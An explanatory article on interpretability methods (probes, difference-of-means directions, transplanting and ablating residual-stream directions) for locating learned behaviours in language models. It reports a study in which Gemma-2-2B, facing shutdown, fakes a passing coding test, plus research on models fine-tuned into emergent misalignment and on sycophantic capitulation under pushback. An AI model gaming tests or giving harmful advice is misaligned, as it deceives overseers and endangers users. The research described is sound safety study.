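# Transplanting and ablating directions in a language model's residual stream to test where a learned behaviour lives

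## The residual stream, directions, and what it means for a behaviour to live somewhere

Transplanting and ablating directions are two experiments in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Both start with a language model that has learned a new behaviour in training, and a pattern in the model's internal numbers that gets stronger or weaker with that behaviour. A transplant copies the pattern into a model, or a run of a model, that lacks the behaviour. An ablation removes the pattern where the behaviour is present. If the behaviour appears when the pattern is added and disappears when it is removed, the pattern probably helps produce it.

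A model trained to give bad medical advice might recommend a brisk walk when a user asks whether chest pain needs a doctor. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained such models from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. They used a dataset released by Turner and colleagues, which contains 7,049 harmful answers to health questions and a matched set of sound answers. The tendency to give harmful answers is a learned behaviour. A known stretch of training produced it, and one can measure it, for instance as the percentage of health questions that get a harmful answer. The question of where in the model this behaviour lives involves several different claims, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model computes.

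### The residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that may be several hundred long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

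In older feed-forward networks each layer's output replaced the previous one. A transformer layer adds to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that arrives at layer l, and F_l(h(l)) is what the layer computes from it. (The attention block also draws on earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) After the last layer, the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. What one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless one of them deletes it. The paper found hints that some components delete information by reading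 it and writing its negative.

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and a token starts as (1, 0, 1). Layer 1 adds (1, 1, 0) and layer 2 adds (0, 0, 1), so the stream then holds (2, 1, 2).

The equation omits normalisation. Before a block uses the vector, the model normalises it, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of its formulas because, for a fixed input, it is close to multiplying by a constant. But an intervention changes the input, and so changes the constant. A large enough addition along one direction will shrink everything else in the version of the vector that the next layer receives.

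### Directions and coordinates

A direction is a vector d of length one in the same space as the residual stream. An activation h is the vector the model computes at a given position and layer. Its coordinate along d is the dot product d·h, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. With d = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and h = (2, 1, 2), the coordinate is 0.6×2 + 0×1 + 0.8×2 = 2.8. Because the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and each layer's output, the coordinate is the sum of their coordinates along d. In this example, the starting vector contributes 1.4, layer 1 contributes 0.6 and layer 2 contributes 0.8.

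We talk about directions instead of the vector's numbered entries because the residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing anything the model does. So there is no general reason for "this advice is dangerous" to sit in entry 300 rather than along some other direction.

The linear representation hypothesis is the popular assumption that a model represents a concept or behaviour as a direction in the residual stream. Part of the case for it is that layers read the stream by multiplying it with matrices, which can pick out a coordinate along a direction with little computation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that normalisation may also encourage models to use directions, since rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction. A good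 deal of evidence also supports the hypothesis. In early word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman". In language models, researchers have trained linear probes, classifiers that use only a weighted sum of an activation's entries, to detect sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and adding the matching direction to the stream often shifts the output accordingly.

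Not every property is represented as a single direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several exceptions, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They object that the claim that *some* properties are linear can't be refuted by any number of exceptions, and they want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, property and dataset. Their examples show that results can depend on the dataset and on how the property is defined. One set of word vectors scored 75% on an analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white stones scored only 62 to 75%, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

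As in the Othello case, a researcher could mislabel a direction in the medical one. They might find a direction that separates harmful from sound advice and call it "harmful medical advice", when the model in fact sorts answers by general recklessness or by how confident they sound.

The length of an activation vector can affect behaviour as well as its direction. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either turned or rescaled the activation vectors of a small model, Pythia-410M, moving them equally far in both cases. For the smallest move, turning raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. But rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement, where a larger move cut accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, compared with 87.9% for turning. Models with another type of normalisation showed a different pattern,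 so the exact split is probably not general. Still, editing a coordinate usually changes the vector's length too, and that change alone may have an effect.

### Fine-tuning and the parent model

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The model before fine-tuning is called the parent. Training changes the weights, which are the numbers in the model's matrices. The weights stay fixed after training, while the model computes new activations for every prompt.

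Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small addition to each chosen matrix. The model then uses W + sBA in place of a matrix W, where s is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, r, is called the rank. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 trains 320,000. Drake and Eberstadt used both methods, with rank 32 for most LoRA runs. Each run made one pass through the data and scored the model only on the answers, so that it learned to give the advice rather than predict the questions.

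For any input, a rank-1 adapter's update BA produces a multiple of one fixed vector, so an adapter on a matrix that writes to the residual stream can push the stream along only one direction. Later layers respond to that push, so the total change in the activations can include other directions.

Since the fine-tuned model began as a copy of its parent, one can compare their activations on the same text. Drake and Eberstadt average each model's activations over a fixed set of prompts, subtract the parent's average from the fine-tuned model's, and call the result the drift. Its dot product with d measures how far the average moved along that direction. If the parent's average in the toy example is (2, 1, 2) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 1, 2.5), the drift is (1, 0, 0.5) and the coordinate rises by 1, from 2.8 to 3.8.

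These differences can be easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuned models, some of them trained on the bad medical advice, with their parents over the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary text. The average difference carried clear signs of the fine-tuning's subject, even though the passages were unrelated to it. When they added a scaled-up difference to the residual stream of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

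Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of them. The medical model is therefore an easy case. A direction that stands out after training on nothing but bad advice might be much fainter in a model that learned the same behaviour during broader training.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that bad medical advice lives in layer 20 may be about **storage**, meaning that training put the change into that layer's weights. In a LoRA model, the change is trivially stored in the adapters as a whole, since switching them all off restores the parent model. But finding out which adapters matter requires experiments on the weights.

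They may instead mean **representation**, in the sense that one can tell from the activations at layer 20 that a harmful answer is coming. A layer can represent a behaviour that its own weights don't store. If training changed only layers 5 to 10, layer 20 keeps the parent's weights, but the stream that reaches it carries whatever the changed layers wrote. In a related result, Drake and Eberstadt found a direction that brought out misbehaviour in a finished model, but steering along that direction during training did not install the misbehaviour.

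The claim may instead be about **dependence**, that the harmful answer reaches the output through layer 20 and would change if something blocked that route. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing dependence from representation. A probe that detects harmful advice in an activation shows that the information is there, but the rest of the network might not use it. The direction could also track only whether the question is about health, and the probe would score just as well on a dataset where health questions get bad answers.

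Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide evidence that misaligned behaviour depends on particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They used LoRA to fine-tune a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice. The model also misbehaved on questions outside medicine, a side effect known as emergent misalignment. They then replaced the contributions of five selected heads with those from the parent model. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, a larger drop than when they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

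So the output depends on those heads, but more than half of the misbehaviour remained without them. This is consistent with the view of Barez and colleagues that a transformer can carry the same information in many places, and that a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism. Dependence on a head also doesn't show that the behaviour is stored there, because a head whose weights never changed will produce different output when altered earlier layers change its input.

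A candidate channel direction, or candidate direction, is a direction that someone has proposed, but not yet causally tested, as the route by which a learned behaviour reaches the output. "Channel" here means a route between a part of the model that writes and a part that reads, much as in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a hand-built channel in which an attention head installed at layer 8 writes a signal wherever the word "did" occurs, and a unit at layer 10 reads the signal and raises the token "good" from rank 920 to rank 3. In machine learning, "channel" also commonly means a single numbered dimension of the vector, such as entry 300 of the 768 in GPT-2 small. A candidate direction normally has some weight on all 768.

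Transplanting and ablating a direction both test whether a behaviour depends on it. A transplant copies an activation, or only its component along the candidate direction, from the model that gives bad advice (the donor) into the parent model (the recipient) while the parent answers a health question. If the parent then gives harmful advice, such as recommending a brisk walk for chest pain, the direction is sufficient for the behaviour in that model and on those prompts. An ablation removes the activation's coordinate along the direction in the model that gives bad advice (now the host), or holds it at a fixed reference value, and lets the computation continue. If harmful answers become rarer, the direction is necessary for some of the behaviour, again in that model and on those prompts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect in both cases as the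 output with the altered activation minus the output without the alteration. One test can succeed where the other fails. If the bad advice has a second route to the output, a transplant may produce it while an ablation barely reduces it. If fine-tuning also changed the later layers that turn the direction into words, an ablation may work in the host while a transplant has no effect in the parent.

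## How candidate directions are found and screened

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, a 2026 study of whether a model's activations show that its reasoning is right, defines a candidate direction by four choices: the label that sorts the examples, the token position, the part of the model, and the method that turns activations into a direction. Changing any of these can give a different vector, so "the harmful-advice direction" refers to the result of one set of choices among many.

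### Means and probes

The simplest method is to average the activations for examples with the behaviour, average the activations for examples without it, and subtract:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, and d = Δμ / ‖Δμ‖

Here μ₁ is the average activation with the behaviour, μ₀ is the average without it, and dividing their difference Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ by its length ‖Δμ‖ gives the unit vector d. Suppose two sound answers have activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1), and two harmful ones have (4, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1). Then μ₀ = (2, 0, 1) and μ₁ = (5, 4, 1), so Δμ = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Along d, the sound answers have coordinates 0.6 and 1.8, and the harmful ones 4.8 and 7.6.

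This method picks up anything that differs on average between the two groups. If most of the harmful answers concern chest pain and most of the sound ones concern rashes, d will partly be a heart-versus-skin direction. Average differences in answer length, tone, and question difficulty will also affect d.

A linear probe learns to tell the groups apart, so it also takes account of how much the activations vary within each group. One kind, the Fisher discriminant, has a simple formula:

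w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The matrix Σ records how much each entry varies within a group and how the entries vary together. If the entries vary independently, the formula divides each entry of Δμ by its variance. For example, if a larger sample gave the same Δμ of (3, 4, 0), with variance 3 in the first entry and 1 in the others, the probe would point along (1, 4, 0). It puts less weight on the first entry because that entry is noisier.

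Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as the probability that the probe scores a random example with the behaviour higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the four-answer example, the probe scores both harmful answers higher than both sound ones, so its AUROC is 1.

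A probe will use any feature that predicts the label, even one that has little effect on the output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a series of directions running from a probe much like Fisher's to the plain difference of means. They tested each direction as a probe and as a steering vector, added to the residual stream to push the output towards a concept. They set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

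Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested 50 concepts in four models and found that the output was 26.4% more sensitive to movement along difference-of-means directions than along probe directions. The difference of means is therefore probably the better starting point for a transplant or an ablation, even when a probe classifies the examples more accurately.

### Sparse features and fine-tuning differences

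Candidates can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training it requires no labels, but someone still has to decide which features relate to bad advice. Choosing those most active on harmful answers can again select features that reflect topic or style instead.

Features that line up with a probe may not be the ones the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) compared the features closest to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B with the features the model used, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that appeared in both changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones.

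Another source of candidate directions for a learned behaviour is the drift, or average activation difference, between the parent and the fine-tuned model. It gives a candidate without any labelled examples of the behaviour. But it captures whatever the training changed, and narrow training changes a lot besides the behaviour of interest. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the information they had extracted from these differences and let it ask the models five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of their 33 fine-tuned models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the differences.

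In the medical case, the drift would probably encode both that the text is health advice and that the advice is bad. Comparing the model with one trained on the matched set of sound medical answers, rather than with the parent model, should cancel much of the health-advice component. Minder and colleagues, however, found little or no readable trace after broad chat training.

### Screening a candidate

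With only a few dozen activations in thousands of dimensions, a difference-of-means direction can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They were studying capitulation, where a model gives a correct answer but switches to a wrong one after the user objects. Their pilot had 52 conversations about 13 questions, and activations with 1,536 entries. The difference of means reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it, and it did about as well at every layer, which was a bad sign. On questions left out of the calculation, it scored 0.53. As they collected more data, the score on the original conversations fell too, from 0.79 with 52 conversations to 0.62 with 355.

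Held-out scoring catches this kind of overfitting by testing a direction only on examples that were not used to build it. Conversations about the same question share most of their text, so holding out one while keeping the others leaks information. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore held out whole questions.

They used matched pairs to control for difficulty and topic. For each question, they took the difference between capitulating and holding firm, then averaged those differences over the questions. This cancels out anything that depends only on the question. A model may capitulate more often on questions that are hard for it, in which case a plain difference of means would separate hard questions from easy ones.

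The shuffled-label null measures what score the procedure produces by chance. Each of its 20 runs shuffles the labels among each question's conversations and repeats the whole calculation. A real direction should beat nearly all of the resulting scores.

A positive control checks that the procedure can find a direction known to exist. The control was the difference between prompts with and without a user objection, which the procedure detected with an AUROC of 1.000. This rules out a broken pipeline. But the test is very easy because the two kinds of prompt contain different text, so passing it doesn't show that the procedure would detect a faint signal.

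### Capitulation under pushback

Both small models failed the screening in that first study. Two months later, Aamir and Bin Adil tested eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026). They took trivia questions from a pool of 568 and objected to the models' answers in four ways: plain doubt, a claim of authority, an emotional appeal, and a report that other people disagree. Each type of objection had five wordings. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the replies. A "flip" was a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. They left out replies that withdrew the answer without giving another.

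Each candidate direction was built from matched pairs, using activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied. To count as usable, a direction had to reach a held-out AUROC of 0.70 and exceed the average shuffled-label score by two standard deviations. These criteria were set before data collection. The positive control scored 1.000 in all eight models.

| Model | Matched questions | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate | Change in flip rate after ablation (95% interval) |
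|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail | not run |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail | not run |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail | not run |
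| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass | not distinguishable from zero: +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Every model except the smallest scored above its shuffled-label threshold, so most had at least a weak signal. Only the three largest reached 0.70. In the Qwen family, the score jumped between 3B and 7B, then fell slightly at 14B. The 14B model may have scored lower because it flipped least often, which left fewer examples to learn from. The Llama scores rose more gradually, but Meta made the two smaller Llamas by cutting down the 8B model, so the three aren't independent evidence about the effect of size.

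Aamir and Bin Adil ablated each direction by removing its coordinate from the residual stream at every layer, and tested the effect on questions they had kept out of the search. In Qwen2.5-7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 27%. The share of withdrawn answers also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model hadn't simply become evasive. Ablating the failing direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B or the marginal one in Llama-3.1-8B had no clear effect.

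### Whether a better probe means a larger effect

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but three ablations are weak evidence for this. If AUROC were unrelated to the size of the effect, the highest-scoring direction would still have the largest effect one time in three. The other two directions are in the wrong order, since the failing one slightly lowered the flip rate and the marginal one slightly raised it.

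The null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B is also weak. Its interval includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the failing direction could matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points by a rough calculation from the intervals. The Llama null result is stronger, because its interval excludes any fall larger than 2 points, but that comparison changes the model family as well as the score. The ablation software also made the Llama model repeat itself in loops in 13% of conversations, with and without the ablation.

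Qwen2.5-14B, the obvious fourth test, passed the gate, but the researchers postponed its planned ablation because of a spending limit. They predict the ablation would have no effect, since the model's score of 0.720 is close to the passing threshold. It would also help to ablate more directions that fail, because ablating only those that pass can't show whether the gate rejects useful ones.

The Qwen2.5-7B direction could also partly represent "the user expressed plain doubt". Each question appeared once with each type of objection, so every matched pair compared two different types. In this model, plain doubt caused a flip where an emotional appeal did not on 49 questions, and the reverse happened on 15.

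Aamir and Bin Adil checked whether the original direction only detects the type of objection by building a separate direction within each type. These directions all pointed at least slightly the same way, which suggests that the original isn't just a type detector. But the agreement was sometimes weak. In Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.10. The ablation result is decent evidence that the direction affects flipping in this model, but weaker evidence that it represents capitulation, because removing a signal for plain doubt could also make the model flip less.

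Other studies give mixed support for the general claim. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a score for how linearly accessible a concept is predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. It attributes the effect to how the direction maps onto the model's output vocabulary, which an ordinary probe doesn't measure. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.64 in one setup and almost zero in another. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it. It is sensible to test high-scoring directions first, but the evidence doesn't support 0.70 as a general threshold.

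### Properties that one can decode but hardly change

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the right answer is easy to define. To close a bracket correctly, the model must track the type of the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also decode the depth (the number of open brackets) and the distance between matching brackets in the nesting structure.

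Removing the depth directions caused no drop in accuracy on the harder versions of the task, even though the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Removing a few distance directions also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

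The model may still use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine which positions attention reads from, and found that the same directions help to set up that link. The model may also hold the information elsewhere.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains how a property can remain readable after a probe's direction is removed. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. In Jiang's bracket-counting transformer, a new probe reached an accuracy of 1.000, the same as the old one, after he removed the old probe's direction. He then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy this way, but less than 3% when he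 removed the same number of random directions. So when ablating one direction has little effect, it's worth training a new probe before concluding that the model doesn't use the property.

The LessWrong post *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes a similar gap for cheating in Gemma-2-2B. The model had failed a coding test seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again, but it could set a variable that faked a pass. Probes on the prompt predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 within the conditions they were trained on. When the author held out a whole condition, the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52. The probes had mostly learned to tell the conditions apart, and these had different cheating rates.

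The author also trained probes on the model's responses and subtracted one of the probes' directions while the model wrote. Averaged over three conditions, cheating didn't change according to one AI judge and fell by 9 points according to another, mainly because of a 30-point fall in a single condition. Subtracting a direction from stories about authorised and unauthorised agents worked much better, cutting cheating from 65% to 20% in one scenario.

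This is weak evidence. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under its rule against LLM-written work, and each suppression condition had only 30 to 50 responses, too few to rule out a 20-point effect. The two judges also gave very different cheating rates for the same unsteered condition, 80% and 33%.

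## Transplanting a state or a direction

Researchers use three operations that transfer different amounts of the donor's activation, so what a successful transplant shows depends on which one they used. Papers name these operations inconsistently, and "patching", "transplant" and "steering" can each refer to more than one of them.

### Three operations

Write h for the recipient's activation at some layer and token position, and h_donor for the donor's activation at the matching place. A whole-state transplant discards h altogether:

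h′ = h_donor

A coordinate transplant sets the recipient's coordinate along the candidate direction d to the donor's value:

h′ = h + (d·h_donor − d·h)d

An additive transplant, usually called steering, adds the direction at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αd

If the recipient is h = (3, 4), the donor is h_donor = (7, 4) and d = (1, 1)/√2, then the recipient's coordinate along d is 7/√2, or about 4.95, and the donor's is 11/√2, or about 7.78. Multiplying the gap of 4/√2 by d gives (2, 2), and the coordinate transplant adds this to h to produce (5, 6). The result matches the donor along d but keeps the recipient's coordinate of −0.71 along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2, where the donor's is 2.12. The second entry is now 6, although it was 4 in both runs. This is expected, because the numbered entries have no special status, but it shows that a coordinate transplant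 can create an activation unlike either original.

Adding d with α = 4/√2 would also turn (3, 4) into (5, 6), but the two operations give different results on other recipients. An activation of (6, 5) already has the donor's coordinate, so a coordinate transplant leaves it unchanged, while the addition moves it to (8, 7), past that coordinate.

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) covers the whole-state and coordinate versions with one formula:

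h′ = h + PPᵀ(h_donor − h)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace to copy. If d is the only column, the operation is the coordinate transplant, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats as the one-dimensional case of subspace patching. If P is the identity matrix, the operation is the whole-state transplant. An intermediate number of columns copies several directions at once.

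A whole-state transplant replaces the recipient's entire state at that position and layer, though later attention blocks still attend to the recipient's other positions. A coordinate transplant preserves everything in the recipient's state perpendicular to d. An additive transplant also preserves the differences between the recipient's prompts along d, because it shifts the state for every prompt by the same amount.

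The three kinds of transplant support different claims. A successful whole-state transplant shows that something in the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. A successful coordinate transplant shows that the donor's value along d is sufficient when combined with the rest of the recipient's activation. This is much closer to the claim we care about, although the edit may still work through a pathway that the model normally leaves inactive, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns. A successful additive transplant shows that adding a certain amount of d is sufficient, but that amount may be far larger than anything the donor exhibits.

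### Why a whole state says little about one direction

In the example, the full step from recipient to donor is (4, 0), which is the sum of (2, 2) along d and (2, −2) perpendicular to it. The whole-state transplant transfers both components. In a model with 3,584 dimensions, it transfers the component along d and those along 3,583 perpendicular directions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) calls the whole-state transplant a rather crude baseline for locating a concept, since one activation carries many variables. The harmful-advice model's activation also reflects the topic, the tone and the word the model is about to write.

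That last item can make the test uninformative. At the last layer and last position, the activation alone determines the next token, so transplanting the whole state there makes the recipient produce the donor's next token, whatever the candidate direction is.

A more useful experiment copies everything except the coordinate along d, which gives (5, 2) in the example. If the recipient still gives harmful advice, copying that coordinate wasn't necessary. If the advice turns harmful only when the transplant includes that coordinate, there is some reason to single out d.

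### Between prompts and between models

The donor and recipient can be the same model run on two prompts, or two models run on the same prompt. In the first case, the weights are the same, but the transplant can carry over any difference between the prompts, such as the illness they ask about, along with the behaviour.

Between models the text is the same and the difference comes from training, so this is the more direct test of a learned behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the method as cross-model activation patching. It compared Llama-7B with two fine-tuned versions on a task that required keeping track of entities in a text. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model was enough to raise Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's performance. The rest of Llama-7B could evidently use the better outputs without any training of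 its own. (This differs from copying the heads' weights, a distinction that *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also draws, because the recipient never computes the output that it receives.)

Copying states is harder in long answers because once the recipient writes a different word from the donor, there is no matching position to copy from. One solution is to run the donor on the recipient's text as it grows. Another is to compute the average difference between the two models' activations in advance and add it to the recipient's activations.

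For each belief, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) averaged the difference between trained and untrained models over 12 questionnaire items. It then added 1, 2 or 4 times this difference to the untrained model at every token position of one layer, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds of the way through the model. The largest shifts on the questionnaire were 13.9, 5.8 and 7.5 points in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each figure is the best of several settings, so a typical setting did worse.

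### Choosing the layer and position

A transplant affects only what the model computes afterwards. If it comes too early, the donor may not have computed the relevant information yet. If it comes too late, other positions may have already read the recipient's original activation.

*Context Is King* (2026) gave models a new order for a set of items and asked which item came a certain number of steps after another. Replacing the activation at one item's token with that of a different item, at early-to-middle layers, made the models answer for the substituted item under the new order. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B was a poor default for steering. Relative to its side effects on unrelated prompts, steering there did almost nothing or backfired, while steering at the layer picked by the study's own score had a positive effect for four of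 five groups of concepts.

A signal may also arrive over several layers. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 0, the answer is 15. They changed what the output positions read from the D token, using a donor prompt with a different D. When they did this only at layer 1, the model gave the donor's answer 67.6% of the time (43% to 81% over three training runs). When they did it at all layers at once, the figure was 99.8%. Someone who saw only the 43% result could easily have concluded that this route was minor.

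However, copying the donor's activations at more layers and positions shows less about any particular activation, because the experiment comes closer to replaying the donor's run.

### Choosing the dose

The donor determines the size of the change in a coordinate transplant, but the researcher has to choose α in an additive transplant, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested strengths of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 5, and the rates of coherent harmful answers were 0.3%, 8.6%, 37.4%, 12.8% and 0%, respectively. Testing only strengths 1 and 5 would have missed this effect. At strength 5, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent.

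A common rule is to choose the layer and strength that bring out the behaviour most while keeping average coherence above a threshold, as *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) does. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) chose its strengths on half of the questions, because choosing them on the test questions would inflate the results. It also searched strengths ten times as large in Gemma as in Qwen, whose activations are shorter. To allow for such differences, *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and storm, expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's average length, from 5% to 50%.

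The natural dose, the size of the actual difference between donor and recipient, is a better reference point for our purposes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared the two. The donor prompts showed ten correct examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, then asked for another. The recipient prompts had the same examples with the answers shuffled. The steering vector was a function vector, an average of the outputs of selected attention heads when the examples are correct.

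The function vector worked, but it was much longer than the typical difference between donor and recipient: 26 times as long in Llama on translation, and 77 times as long in Qwen on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. Scaled down to that typical length, it did very little. Transplanting the last token's whole state at the same layer also did very little, achieving under 2% of the effect of replacing that token's activation at this layer and every later one. The full-strength vector achieved 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

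The comparison puts the single-layer transplant at a disadvantage, because replacing the last token's activation at every later layer includes the final layer, which guarantees the donor's output. Shih and colleagues do show that steering can produce the donor's answer without recreating the donor's state, but they picked two settings where steering worked well, so their result doesn't show how often this happens. For a learned behaviour, an additive transplant at 26 times the natural size would be weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

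### Whole states against single directions

Shih and colleagues also found a case where changing a few directions had as much effect as transplanting the whole residual-stream state. They fine-tuned models to follow a series of moves and write down the task's state after each one. Part of that state was a hidden bit, which was 0 or 1 depending on the order of the moves. They left the token that recorded the current bit unchanged but shifted its activation by the average difference between the bit's two values, using at most 16 directions.

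The researchers then looked at cases where the original and edited states should lead to different next bits. The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% when they edited random directions. Replacing the whole activation worked no better. Editing one direction was enough for the full effect under the first set of rules, and editing two was enough under the second. When they changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match. This is good evidence that the model computed with the edited value and wasn't just being pushed towards an answer.

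Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared an output format with a tendency to make things up. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2-2B always wrapped the output in code-block markers. An explicit instruction not to do this always worked. They transplanted the whole state from runs with the instruction into runs without it, at layers 20 to 25 of 26. This removed the markers in all 10 attempts across this model and Gemma 3-1B.

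Adding a single direction, the difference between the output weights for an opening brace and those for the code-block marker, had the same effect. Added at the same layers with a strength of 3.5, it removed the markers on every query and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Galeone and colleagues report that the added vector was 0.6% of the activation's length, but their own estimate of that length, about 70, would make it 5% at each layer.

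They conclude that the format is an overlay, separable from the content. The single-direction result is more convincing evidence for this than the whole-state transplant, which is weak for two reasons. The layers are so late that the activation may mostly encode the choice between two opening tokens. The prompts also came in matched pairs, and if donor and recipient contained the same question, the content would stay the same whether or not it was separable from the format.

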